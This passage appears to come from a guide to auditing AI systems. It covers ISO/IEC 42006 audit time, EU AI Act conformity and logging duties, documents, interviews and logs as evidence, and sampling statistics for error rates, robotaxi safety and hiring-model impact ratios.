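The time available also limits what auditors can examine. ISO/IEC 42006 has a mandatory annex on audit time. In the final draft of early 2025, ISO has headings in this annex for the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and for the factors that adjust the result. The certifier Sensiba gives the baseline figures it attributes to the standard, from which these rows come:

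| People involved in the AI life cycle | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Multiple roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 11–15 | 6 days | 4 days | 8 days |
| 46–65 | 10 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

Audit time is measured in auditor days, so two auditors working for two days use four. Contractors, part-time staff and employees who split their time between AI and other work count as fractions of a full-time post. Sensiba describes an AI producer as responsible for the full life cycle of an AI product, from design to deployment.

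Suppose the hiring supplier has eight full-time staff and two half-time contractors working on the model, equivalent to nine full-time posts. As an AI producer, the company starts with a baseline of five auditor days. ISMS.online puts stage 1 at one to three days, which would leave two to four for stage 2 and the remaining work, including the report.

The certifier then adjusts the baseline. NSAI scores factors such as regulated sectors, the complexity of the AI systems, sensitive or high-risk uses, and arrangements with third parties, and converts the scores into percentages. A hypothetical 20% adjustment for the hiring model would bring the audit to six days. Any time spent evaluating corrections of nonconformities is extra.

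The baseline does not depend on the number of decisions, which is also not among the factors NSAI lists. The supplier starts with five days whether its model scores 50,000 applications a year or 5 million. If it automated its monitoring and cut the team from twelve to nine, the baseline would fall from six days to five, even if sales doubled that year.

This makes some sense for auditing processes, since the minutes of four quarterly reviews take the same time to read at either volume. It makes less sense for assessing harm, because a fault that affects one application in a thousand would affect 50 people a year at the lower volume and 5,000 at the higher one. The adjustment for high-risk uses may capture part of that difference, but only if the certifier treats scale as part of the risk.

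### What the EU AI Act requires instead

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates particular AI systems according to their risk and classifies hiring as a high-risk use. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, which in the example is the supplier. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists requirements for risk management, data quality, logging, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

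Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up a quality management system under Article 17 of the Act, with procedures for design, testing, data management and monitoring after sale. Before the sale, it must also write technical documentation covering how the system works, how the provider developed it and how it performed in tests, and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

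For hiring systems, the provider does this assessment itself. It verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation and declares that the hiring system complies. Some biometric systems require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated, for example when the provider has not fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can demand further tests. AI in regulated products such as medical devices goes through the assessment procedure for the product.

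The supplier of the hiring model could therefore have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside body that covers only the supplier's management, and an EU declaration that covers the model but that no outsider has checked. Regulators can still inspect the documentation later. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no numerical limit for error, so somebody has to decide what is appropriate for hiring. In a white paper on European AI standards, Galisai (2026) recommends that general standards define the processes and the evidence, and that profiles for each sector set thresholds and acceptance criteria.

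These high-risk rules do not apply yet. The original date for hiring systems was August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July, amended the Act before they took effect. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring.
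- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU product law.

Late standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards for high-risk systems by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed both deadlines. The standards matter because they can give providers a presumption of conformity. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers.

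The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems. According to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October. It was still the only one when the Parliament's researchers updated their briefing a week later. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a clearer route to showing conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17". A supplier that follows it still needs other evidence that its hiring model is accurate enough, because the standards for the remaining requirements are unfinished.

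ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Some lawyers had expected that it would, and DLA Piper (2024) described this benefit as one of the most obvious incentives to adopt the standard. But the European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires. A supplier may be able to reuse some of its procedures, but it cannot present the certificate as proof of compliance.

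### The argument over process certificates

The best argument for certifying processes is that an outside body can check them repeatedly. A test result applies to the version tested, and the supplier may retrain its model a month later. A rule that staff must test every version before release also covers future versions, and an auditor can return each year to check whether staff followed it. This check requires no ground truth about the applicants, and a second auditor who looks at the same release records should reach much the same finding.

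The European consumer organisation ANEC has accepted a version of this argument. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it welcomes EN 18286, which ANEC and its experts helped to write, because the standard translates legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". Galisai lists difficulties that are also reasons to check processes: AI systems can behave unpredictably, depend on their data and change over their life cycle, and methods for evaluating them are immature.

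Critics reply that buyers read the certificate as a statement about the product. An employer who wants to know whether a hiring model treats applicants fairly may take a certificate with "AI" in its title as evidence that it does. The sales language encourages this reading. NSAI tells companies that ISO/IEC 42001 can help them "demonstrate reliability to clients", and suggests that certification may decide whether others see them as a hazard or as trustworthy. ANEC similarly tells consumers that EN 18286 means stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI.

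These passages are evidence of how organisations promote the standards, but a survey would be better evidence of how buyers understand them. Still, the ban on putting the certifier's mark on products would have little purpose if nobody were likely to misread it. The notice about labelling protects only buyers who see the certificate itself, and many will see just a logo or a sentence on the supplier's website.

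Verified release tests are useful to an employer if they measure what the employer cares about. Certified firms may also get better results, but the long-run studies of this come from other industries.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier must confirm on request whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is, but it treats nearly everything else it learns about the client as confidential. The certificate gives the version number of the statement of applicability but does not list the controls, so the employer has to ask the supplier for that list, and for the test results of the version of the system it is about to buy.

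## Documents, interviews and logs as audit evidence

Much of the evidence in an algorithmic audit comes from the audited organisation, as documents, interview answers, or logs, the records that software makes automatically while it runs. The test results that a supplier sends to an employer, for example, are the supplier's own document. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pragmatic auditing* that auditors who work only from what developers disclose have to trust that it is correct. Auditors with access to the databases or the model can check it.

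### Documents

A document by itself is evidence that somebody wrote something, usually by a known date. Sometimes this is enough for a finding. If the supplier's risk assessment from January lists applicants with foreign degrees as a group the model might score too low, the supplier can't later claim that nobody foresaw the problem. A missing document can be just as useful. If the supplier's procedure requires a bias report before every release and there is none for the current version, the auditor can record a nonconformity.

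Most other conclusions need a second source:

| Document | What it establishes by itself | What to match it with |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The limits the organisation set | Settings in the live software |
| Data description | What the developers say they trained the model on | The training data |
| Model description | The developers' account of the model's purpose, version and performance | The version in use, and a repeat of the tests |
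| Test report | The results somebody reported | The test data and code |
| Risk assessment | The harms the organisation foresaw | Complaints, incident records and later changes |

Test reports need particular care because their writers choose how to measure the model's quality. Benbouzid and colleagues count more than 20 such measures, many of which contradict one another. Test reports can also omit details that a reader would need, even when they are written under a formal standard. This has happened with validation reports under ASB 018, a US standard for software that interprets DNA mixtures.

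The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), relied on documents and interviews when it audited providers of AI hiring tools between August 2023 and May 2024. *AI tools in recruitment* (ICO, 2024) reports that the auditors found tools that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and cases where accuracy testing was lacking. The auditors made 296 recommendations, and the providers accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. Documents and interviews can therefore expose serious problems, but the methods the ICO lists do not include running the tools on test applicants, and the ICO calls its findings a "snapshot in time".

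Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment* describes a case in which a provider may have trained and tested its tool on the same data and so missed accuracy and bias problems. A model can do well on applications it has already learned from and badly on new ones. The provider's test report could therefore have been honest but misleading, and an auditor would have had to compare the training and test data to notice.

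Documents also can't reveal a harm that nobody at the organisation thought of. Benbouzid and colleagues suggest asking the developers for a structured argument that their system is good enough to use. The auditor can challenge its assumptions and evidence instead of only checking the system against the developers' own definition of quality.

### Four checks on a model description

The 2025 draft of ISO's guidelines for auditing management systems has an annex on verifying information, which includes checking whether it is complete, correct, consistent and current. Auditors can apply these checks to a model card, a short document that describes a model and how its developers trained and tested it. *Checklist for AI Auditing*, which Galdon Clavell wrote for the European Data Protection Board, lists what a card should contain, including the version history, intended uses, data sources, decision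 variables and effects on protected groups.

Suppose the hiring supplier hands over a card for version 3.2 of its model:

- Complete: the card should contain everything expected. It gives selection rates for men and women but nothing on age or ethnicity, which the auditor expected it to cover.
- Correct: the content should agree with other reliable sources. According to the card, the developers trained the model on 120,000 applications, but the training file contains 96,000.
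- Consistent: the card should agree with itself and with related documents. It recommends a threshold of 75, while the user manual recommends 70.
- Current: the card should be up to date. The logs show that version 3.4 has been scoring applicants since April.

The auditor can find the missing groups and the conflicting thresholds by reading documents, but needs the training file and the logs to find the other two faults.

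A card could also pass all four checks without answering the main question. For example, it might correctly report that the model agrees with past managers on 85% of applicants. The auditor could confirm that figure without learning whether those managers had chosen well.

### Two early trials

Benbouzid and colleagues tested their audit procedure in two pilots with members of etami, a consortium for ethical and trustworthy AI. One of the audited systems came from an industrial supplier and was close to market. It recommends settings for a safety component that must work at different temperatures and on slopes. Engineers used to calibrate the component by hand, and they still choose the settings from the model's ranked list.

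The auditors could settle some questions by working with the product owner, the lead machine-learning developer and the lead user-interface designer. They made no recommendation on privacy because the tool collected no new personal data and already complied with data protection law. They also found that the interface did not make clear how uncertain the tool's recommendations were, or that an expert should still supervise their use.

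The auditors could not determine whether engineers relied too heavily on the tool, because it did not log which recommendations the engineers chose. They proposed logging the choices and checking them afterwards, or shuffling the list in a trial to see whether engineers still picked the top recommendation when a better one was lower down. They also wanted the developers to document what performance was acceptable in different conditions. The auditors could not examine some of the data and models from development because these were no longer accessible.

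The other pilot covered the vision system of GARMI, a research robot that helps elderly people with tasks such as rehabilitation exercises. If the system classifies a patient's facial expression as pain, the robot stops the exercise. The project had undergone a substantial ethical analysis but did not yet have enough records on its data and models for the auditors to audit the whole system. They identified what the team should document and postponed the fairness assessment until there was evidence to examine. The audit therefore did not establish whether the robot recognises pain equally well in different patients.

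The trial included only two pilots, and Benbouzid and colleagues do not report having a second team audit the same systems to see whether it would reach the same findings. But the auditors did face concrete obstacles, because some of the supplier's records were already gone and the robot's did not exist yet. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should check whether a system is auditable before they plan the audit, and that developers should involve auditors early. They also suggest a chart showing readers which stages of development the auditors examined and which they could not.

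### Interviews

An interview is often the quickest way to learn how people use a score. A recruiter might explain that they sort applicants by score and stop reading once they have enough good candidates. In a busy week, this could raise the real cut-off from the official 70 to 82, which the written procedure would not mention. ISO's draft advises auditors to interview the people who do the work, normally at their usual workplace, and to start by asking them to describe what they do. It also advises auditors to go over a summary of the answers with them at the end.

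An interview by itself is good evidence of what somebody knows or believes. If the manager in charge of the quarterly reviews can't explain what an impact ratio is, the auditor has reason to doubt the reviews. An interview is weaker evidence of what people do, even when they answer honestly.

In the ICO's later work on employers, most thought that their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence showed that no person was meaningfully involved, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The ICO's own *Recruitment rewired* is more cautious, concluding that many employers are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". The evidence came from over 30 employers that talked to the regulator voluntarily, as SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes. This sample can't establish how common the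 mistake is among all employers, but the finding is a good reason to check an employer's description of its own process before accepting it.

The ICO counts human involvement if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. An auditor can ask about authority and competence in an interview, but needs records to check whether anyone used them. Suppose a recruiter at the example employer says they read every application before confirming a rejection. The system rejected 41,000 applicants last year. At three minutes each, reading those applications would take 2,050 hours, more than most people work in a year. If the log also shows the recruiter confirming 400 rejections within one minute, the auditor can reject the claim.

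A low number of overruled decisions would be weaker evidence, because a careful recruiter might simply agree with the model.

Under ISO's draft, a guide appointed by the audited organisation helps the auditors identify people to interview, so an employer could steer the auditors towards its most conscientious recruiters. The auditors can avoid this by picking names from the log of who confirmed rejections.

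Interviews can also explain patterns in the records. A log might show that recruiters overruled the model far more often in June, and a recruiter might explain that a manager had asked for more local graduates. But interviews with recruiters can't establish how often the model rejects good applicants, because recruiters have no way of knowing.

### What a log must contain

To reconstruct a single decision, the auditor needs at least the six items below. The entries are invented.

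| Item | Example | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original CV and the data the software extracted from it | Whether the software misread the CV |
| Model version | 3.2 | Which model to rerun |
| Score | 68 | What the model contributed to the decision |
| Threshold | 70 | Whether the score led to a rejection |
| Human action | Recruiter 14 confirmed the rejection | Who could have changed the result |
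| Time | Scored at 14:06:31, confirmed at 14:06:33 | The order of events, and how long the recruiter took |

With these items, the auditor can run version 3.2 on the same input and see whether it produces 68 again. If it doesn't, the log may be wrong, or the stored model may not be the one that made the decision. *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes*, by Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues, recommends a similar check, in which internal auditors pick a past run of the model at random and repeat it independently. How many decisions to repeat is a question of sampling.

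A reliable log can also establish selection rates for the whole year if the employer knows which group each applicant belongs to. The ICO found that some providers guessed gender or ethnicity from an application, or just from a name. It considers such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. An impact ratio based on them could be wrong even if the log recorded every decision correctly.

A log of this kind does not explain why the model gave a score of 68 or establish that the applicant deserved it.

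### Logging duties and the unfinished standard

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor how it operates. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. It has no such list for hiring systems, so it does not expressly require them to log the threshold.

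Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the provider and the organisation using the system each to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An auditor who visits once a year could therefore find that the logs of half the year's decisions no longer exist. By contrast, Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

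Standards are to supply the details, and the main international one is ISO/IEC 24970. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft put to a vote in November 2025, describes a log entry as typically combining data with details such as the time and source of the event. It requires logging that lets people trace connections between events, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. In the hiring example, the supplier's software may log the score while the employer's software logs the recruiter's action. Nobody can link the two records unless both use the same application number.

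Under the draft, a risk assessment determines which events to log. The technical documentation must justify the criteria for that choice, so an auditor can ask why the supplier did not log changes to the threshold. But according to the draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage in June 2026, according to Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). A European standard, EN 18229-1, is to refer to it and connect it to the Act. CEN-CENELEC put the draft, *prEN 18229-1*, out for consultation on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027. If that date holds, suppliers of hiring systems will have about six months to apply the standard before the Act's duties begin in December 2027.

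### Checking that a log is complete and unaltered

An auditor has to compare a log with a separate record to find missing entries, unless the entries have serial numbers with gaps. Suppose the employer's website sent 50,000 confirmation emails to applicants, but the log contains only 49,400 scored applications. The auditor looks up the missing 600 and finds that all of them used the same file format. The software had failed to open these files, so it made no decision on those applicants. The log was accurate about every application in it, so a sample of its entries would not have revealed the fault.

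The auditor should also ask what happens when logging fails. ISO/IEC's draft requires the documentation to cover such failures, such as the log running out of memory.

To find out whether anyone has altered the log, the auditor first checks who has permission to edit or delete entries. Some systems use storage that doesn't allow changes. Others add a hash to each entry, a short code calculated from the data that will almost certainly be different if the data changes. If each entry also contains the previous entry's hash, someone who changes an old entry must recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change.

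A supplier that controls the whole log could rewrite it and recompute the hashes. The supplier can rule this out by sending the latest hash to an outside party every day, because a rewritten log would no longer match the hashes already sent. But the hashes protect only what the software originally wrote, so if a recruiter clicks "reviewed" without opening the application, the log will preserve that false entry.

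### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

Because the employer has performance records only for the people it hired, it can count its poor hires but not its wrongful rejections. In the invented figures from the first section, 4,000 of the 41,000 rejected applicants would have done the job well. If only 400 of them would have, the false negative rate would be about 6% instead of 40%, but the documents, interviews and logs could be the same, so the auditor could not use them to tell which rate was correct.

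Records can show that some rejections were wrong. If the job requires a driving licence and the system rejected an applicant for lacking one, a copy of the licence in the file proves the mistake. But this works only for mistakes about recorded facts, and most judgements about who would be good at a job are not about such facts.

Other evidence can partly replace the missing outcomes. Experienced recruiters can reread a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores, though this measures their opinion, not job performance. If the employer lowers its threshold from 70 to 65, it will learn how some applicants with scores between 65 and 69 perform, but nothing about those who scored 20. It could also interview a random sample of low-scoring applicants and hire some of them, which would produce direct evidence but would mean experimenting on real vacancies.

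The gap also affects later versions of the model. If the supplier retrains it on the performance of people the employer hired, nearly all of the examples will be applicants the old version scored highly. The training data will therefore contain little evidence of the old version's mistakes about applicants it scored lower.

### When a finding expires

A finding about decisions applies only to the model version, settings and applicants that produced the evidence, so a finding on version 3.2 is not evidence of how version 3.4 treats applicants. If the log records the version for each decision, the auditor can at least state which decisions the finding covers.

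A change in the applicants can overturn a finding even if the model stays the same. In the example, group B had 20,000 applicants, of whom 3,000 reached an interview, and the impact ratio was 0.75. Suppose an advertising campaign brings in another 10,000 applicants from group B, of whom only 400 are qualified. The model treats them as before, passing 45% of the qualified and 7.5% of the unqualified:

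- Qualified and passed: 400 × 45% = 180
- Unqualified and passed: 9,600 × 7.5% = 720
- New selection rate for group B: (3,000 + 180 + 720) ÷ 30,000 = 13%
- New impact ratio: 13% ÷ 20% = 0.65

An employer that required a ratio of at least 0.7 would go from conformity to nonconformity, although neither of the model's error rates had changed.

Before extending a finding beyond the audit date, the auditor needs evidence that the system has not changed. Galdon Clavell's checklist has the auditor check whether each version has a digital signature (a code that stops matching if anyone changes the files) and whether the version history includes the training parameters. Tortosa Illana and colleagues would have auditors check that authorised managers approved each change, that users tested it before it went live, and that someone monitors changes to key settings. The threshold should count as one of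 those settings. If the supplier has retrained the model, the auditor could use these records to decide what to test again.

The employer also has to monitor who is applying and what happens to them. Benbouzid and colleagues suggest running tests during normal use, for example by calculating a fairness measure after every batch of decisions and recording when it falls below a limit. They also suggest starting a new audit on a fixed schedule or after events such as a move to a new social context or a build-up of complaints.

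In the example, monthly selection rates would have shown the effect of the advertising campaign, but not the effect of a new version of the system that passes the same share of group B while picking more of the wrong people.

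## Sampling a system's outputs

An auditor with a complete log can see all 50,000 decisions the hiring system made last year, but still has to choose which ones to examine closely. The auditor in the shaft factory likewise chose 20 of 160 gauges to examine. How much an auditor can infer about the rest depends on the size of the sample and how it was chosen.

### ISO's sampling guidance

Under the sampling annex to the 2025 draft of ISO 19011, the auditor sets an objective, defines the population (the full set of items the conclusion is about), chooses a method and a sample size, draws the sample, and documents the results. Defining the population takes care when software is involved. "All scored applications", for example, leaves out any files the software could not open.

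In judgement-based sampling, auditors use their experience to pick items, for example by looking at known risks or recent changes. In the hiring system, they might pick CVs with foreign degrees, unusual layouts or scores just below the threshold of 70. This is a good way to find faults, but ISO acknowledges that it allows no statistical estimate of the uncertainty. If the software misread 12 of 40 hand-picked CVs, the auditor can't conclude that it misreads 30% of all CVs.

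In statistical sampling, the auditor selects items at random and can therefore calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. ISO divides statistical sampling into two types, according to the kind of result. Attribute-based sampling suits results with two possible values, such as whether the software read a CV correctly. Variable-based sampling suits results on a continuous range, such as how many points a score changes when the auditor reruns the model.

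### What 95% confidence means

Sampling risk is the chance that a sample leads the auditor to a conclusion the whole population would not support. ISO's draft equates a sampling risk of 5% with a confidence level of 95%, and explains that 5 out of 100 "of the samples examined" will not reflect the actual values. This explanation makes sense only if it counts whole samples, though the wording could also be read as five of the 100 items in a single sample.

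Suppose 100 auditors each draw their own random sample of 20 gauges and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the number of overdue gauges in the factory. About 95 of the intervals, or slightly more, will contain the true number. An auditor with only one sample can't tell whether their interval is one of these. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds, not the share of gauges that are in date.

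The intervals can be wide. If the auditor in the factory picked the 20 gauges at random and found two overdue, the 95% interval runs from 3 to 48 overdue gauges out of 160. Two overdue gauges are enough to break the rule, so the finding of nonconformity is secure, but the auditor can learn little from the sample about how widespread the problem is.

### Questions that still need a sample

A computer can calculate selection rates from every entry in a log as easily as from 300 of them. The impact ratio of 0.75 in the hiring example is calculated from all of last year's applicants, so it carries no sampling risk as a description of last year.

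Sampling remains necessary when a person has to judge whether an output was correct. If it takes three minutes to compare a CV with the data the software extracted from it, checking 50,000 CVs would take 2,500 hours.

Even an auditor who uses the whole log relies on a sample when making predictions about next year's applicants. Last year's 50,000 applicants are not a random sample for that purpose, because the mix of applicants can change.

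Auditors can test a system on invented inputs that have not yet occurred. Clark (2018), in *The Machine Learning Audit*, suggested testing a loan model on every combination of three types of neighbourhood, three income levels and the region's main ethnic groups, and running the same inputs several times to check that the results are consistent. Clark, then an auditor at the bank Capital One, presented this as the traditional audit technique of sampling. But because the cases are invented, the model's refusal rate on them does not show what share of real applicants it refuses. The method is closer to a controlled test, in which the auditor decides what differs between cases.

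### When the sample contains no failures

Suppose the auditor draws 300 CVs at random, compares each with the extracted data and finds no mistakes. The software may still misread some of the others. The auditor can calculate an upper limit for p, the share of all CVs that it misreads:

1. The chance that one randomly drawn CV is free of mistakes is 1 − p.
2. The chance that all n CVs in the sample are free of mistakes is (1 − p)^n.
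3. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
4. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large samples.

If the share of CVs the system misreads, p, were above the limit, a sample with no misread CVs would turn up less than 5% of the time. For a sample of 300 CVs the limit is about 1%, which still allows up to about 500 misread CVs among the year's 50,000.

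| Clean cases checked | 95% upper limit | Possible failures in 50,000 | Checking time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 1,500 | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | about 500 | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 50 | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 5 | 1,500 hours |

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs to check about 30,000 cases and find no failures. If the auditor wants a conclusion only about last year's 50,000 applications, about 22,500 are enough, because that sample covers nearly half of them.

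A single misread CV among 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If a rare fault affects 50 applicants a year, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of them.

The calculation assumes that the auditor drew the cases at random and that the reviewers recognise every failure. Three hundred applications from one week in March support a conclusion only about that week. If reviewers notice only half of the misread CVs, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate.

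### Road deaths and driverless miles

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, with deaths as the failures and miles as the sample. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about 294 million miles without a death. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* uses the same rule to estimate that it takes about 300 million miles without a fatality to show an average of 100 million miles between fatal crashes.

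The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. If nobody had died in a crash involving its cars, the upper limit on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles. That is above the current national rate and about equal to the full-year 2025 rate in TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), so even a record with no deaths would not quite have shown that the cars' death rate is lower than the national rate.

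Zipper reports in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. That is 1.6 per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 5.7, so the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the national death rate to more than five times that rate. The comparison is rough because a fatal crash can kill several people and the national figure includes freeways. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary by place, and agrees that it has not driven enough miles to test fatalities separately.

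When events are more frequent, it takes less time to reach a conclusion. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly 3 instead of 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but the gap could partly reflect differences in when and how the cars drive.

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but over only 8.6 million miles. At the human rate, we would expect about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none, so the absence of serious crashes is weak evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer.

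Waymo pools data from all its software releases, since splitting the miles by release would reduce its ability to detect differences. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a new version might be much more dangerous. Resetting measures the safety of the current version, but from very little data, while pooling gives a more precise estimate of the fleet's past safety. A supplier that updates its hiring model every month faces the same tradeoff.

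### The uncertainty in an impact ratio

Suppose a smaller employer interviews 160 of 400 applicants from group A and 34 of 100 from group B. The selection rates are 40% and 34%, so the impact ratio is 0.85. This is above 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule" that auditors often borrow from US employment practice. If the employer had interviewed three fewer applicants from group B, the ratio would have been 0.775, which is below the threshold.

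A confidence interval takes this element of chance into account. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because chance errors in the logarithm are more symmetrical. The standard error, which measures the typical size of those errors, is:

SE = √[(1 − p_A) / (n_A × p_A) + (1 − p_B) / (n_B × p_B)]

Here p is a group's selection rate and n is its number of applicants. For this employer, SE = √(0.60/160 + 0.66/34) = 0.152. The 95% interval runs from 0.85 × e^(−1.96 × 0.152) to 0.85 × e^(1.96 × 0.152), or about 0.63 to 1.15. The figures are compatible with either a large disadvantage or a small advantage for group B.

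With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 0.77 to 0.93. It no longer includes 1, so the auditor can conclude that the system selects group B at a lower rate, but it still extends below and above the 0.8 threshold. The employer would need about 24 times the original data, or some 12,000 applicants, for the whole interval to lie above it. In the main hiring example, with 50,000 applicants and a ratio of 0.75, the interval is about 0.72 to 0.78, entirely below 0.8.

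These intervals matter when the auditor wants to know how the system tends to treat applicants like these. If a rule concerns only the ratio among last year's applicants, as a simple reporting duty like New York City's might, the auditor can calculate that ratio exactly.

When the interval includes 0.8, the auditor needs a rule for reaching a finding. The auditor could require the whole interval to be above 0.8, but many small employers with fair systems would then fail. Alternatively, the auditor could report nonconformity only if the whole interval is below 0.8, but the small employer could then pass with a ratio of 0.65 because it has so few applicants. Whoever sets the criteria should choose between these rules before anyone sees the figures. ISO's draft suggests that reports could include the sample size, selection method and confidence level, which would at least let readers see that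 the data were inconclusive.

### Small and overlapping groups

The problem gets worse when an auditor looks at combinations of characteristics, such as women over 50 from a particular ethnic group. Two sexes, seven ethnic groups and four age bands make 56 combinations. Even with 5,000 applicants, the average group has only about 89 people, and some will have far fewer.

Suppose one such group in the main example has 50 applicants, of whom five reach an interview. Its selection rate is 10%, half that of group A, but the 95% interval for its impact ratio runs from about 0.22 to 1.15. The interval formula is only approximate with counts this small, and it would require dividing by zero if nobody in the group reached an interview.

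Comparing every group with the most-selected one also creates false alarms. If a system gives every applicant in ten groups of 100 the same 40% chance of an interview, the highest selection rate will typically be around 47% and the lowest around 33% by luck alone. The lowest impact ratio will then be about 0.7, so a fair system would usually fail the 0.8 threshold.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors should stop comparing single figures with fixed thresholds for this reason. The practice produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which forms part of Ferrara's thesis, proposes a different method for each case:

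- For large groups, the auditor divides the difference in selection rates by its standard error and checks whether the result is too large to attribute to chance. This is called a Wald test.
- For small groups, the auditor uses a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible selection rates and updates it with the data. The resulting intervals work at any sample size and approach those of the Wald test as the group grows.

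The Bayesian method can give a usable interval for a group with no interviews. Its starting assumptions affect the result more when there is little data, so the auditor should disclose them.

Neither method can make up for too little data. Ferrara describes a minimal detectable disparity for each group size, and a "no-power zone" where the data are too sparse to reject the hypothesis that the system is fair. An auditor who reports "no significant difference" for a group in that zone should also report how large a difference the test could have detected.

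Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor runs 56 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a completely fair system will produce at least one false alarm 94% of the time. The auditor can use a stricter standard for each test, but will then miss more real differences.

### Missing and guessed group membership

More applicants do not help if the auditor does not know which groups they belong to. Suppose the smaller employer had another 50 applicants who did not state their group, and that 18 of them reached an interview. The auditor can calculate the two extremes:

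- If all 18 belonged to group A and the 32 rejected applicants to group B, group B's selection rate would be 34/132, or 26%, against 43% for group A. Dividing B's rate by A's gives 0.60.
- If all 18 belonged to group B and the 32 to group A, group B's rate would be 52/118, or 44%, against 37% for group A. Dividing B's rate by A's gives 1.19.

Only 9% of applicants withheld their group, yet the range of results possible given their missing answers is about as wide as the confidence interval for the original figures. Collecting more data narrows the confidence interval, but not this range if the same share of applicants withhold their group. The extremes of the range are unlikely, and the auditor could narrow it by following up with a random sample of those who did not answer.

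Guessing group membership from names, as some providers of hiring tools have done, can be worse than leaving the answer blank. In the main example, suppose a tool guesses wrongly for one in five people in each group, regardless of whether they were selected:

| | Guessed to be in group A | Guessed to be in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 28,000 | 22,000 |
| Passed to interview | 5,400 | 3,600 |
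| Selection rate | 19.3% | 16.4% |

The impact ratio appears to be 0.85 when the true figure is 0.75, because wrong guesses about group membership mix the two groups and make them look more alike. The 95% interval is about 0.82 to 0.88, so the auditor would report with apparent precision that the system meets a threshold it fails. If the errors are related to the decision, they could push the ratio in either direction. To correct for this, the auditor needs to find out how often the guesses are wrong, for example by asking a random sample of applicants which group they belong to.

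### Looking at the data more than once

An ordinary significance test assumes a sample size fixed in advance. This assumption fails when an employer tests its system's results every month, or when an auditor keeps checking cases until a problem appears. If an auditor repeats a test with a nominal 5% chance of a false alarm at ten equally spaced points as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. If the auditor keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

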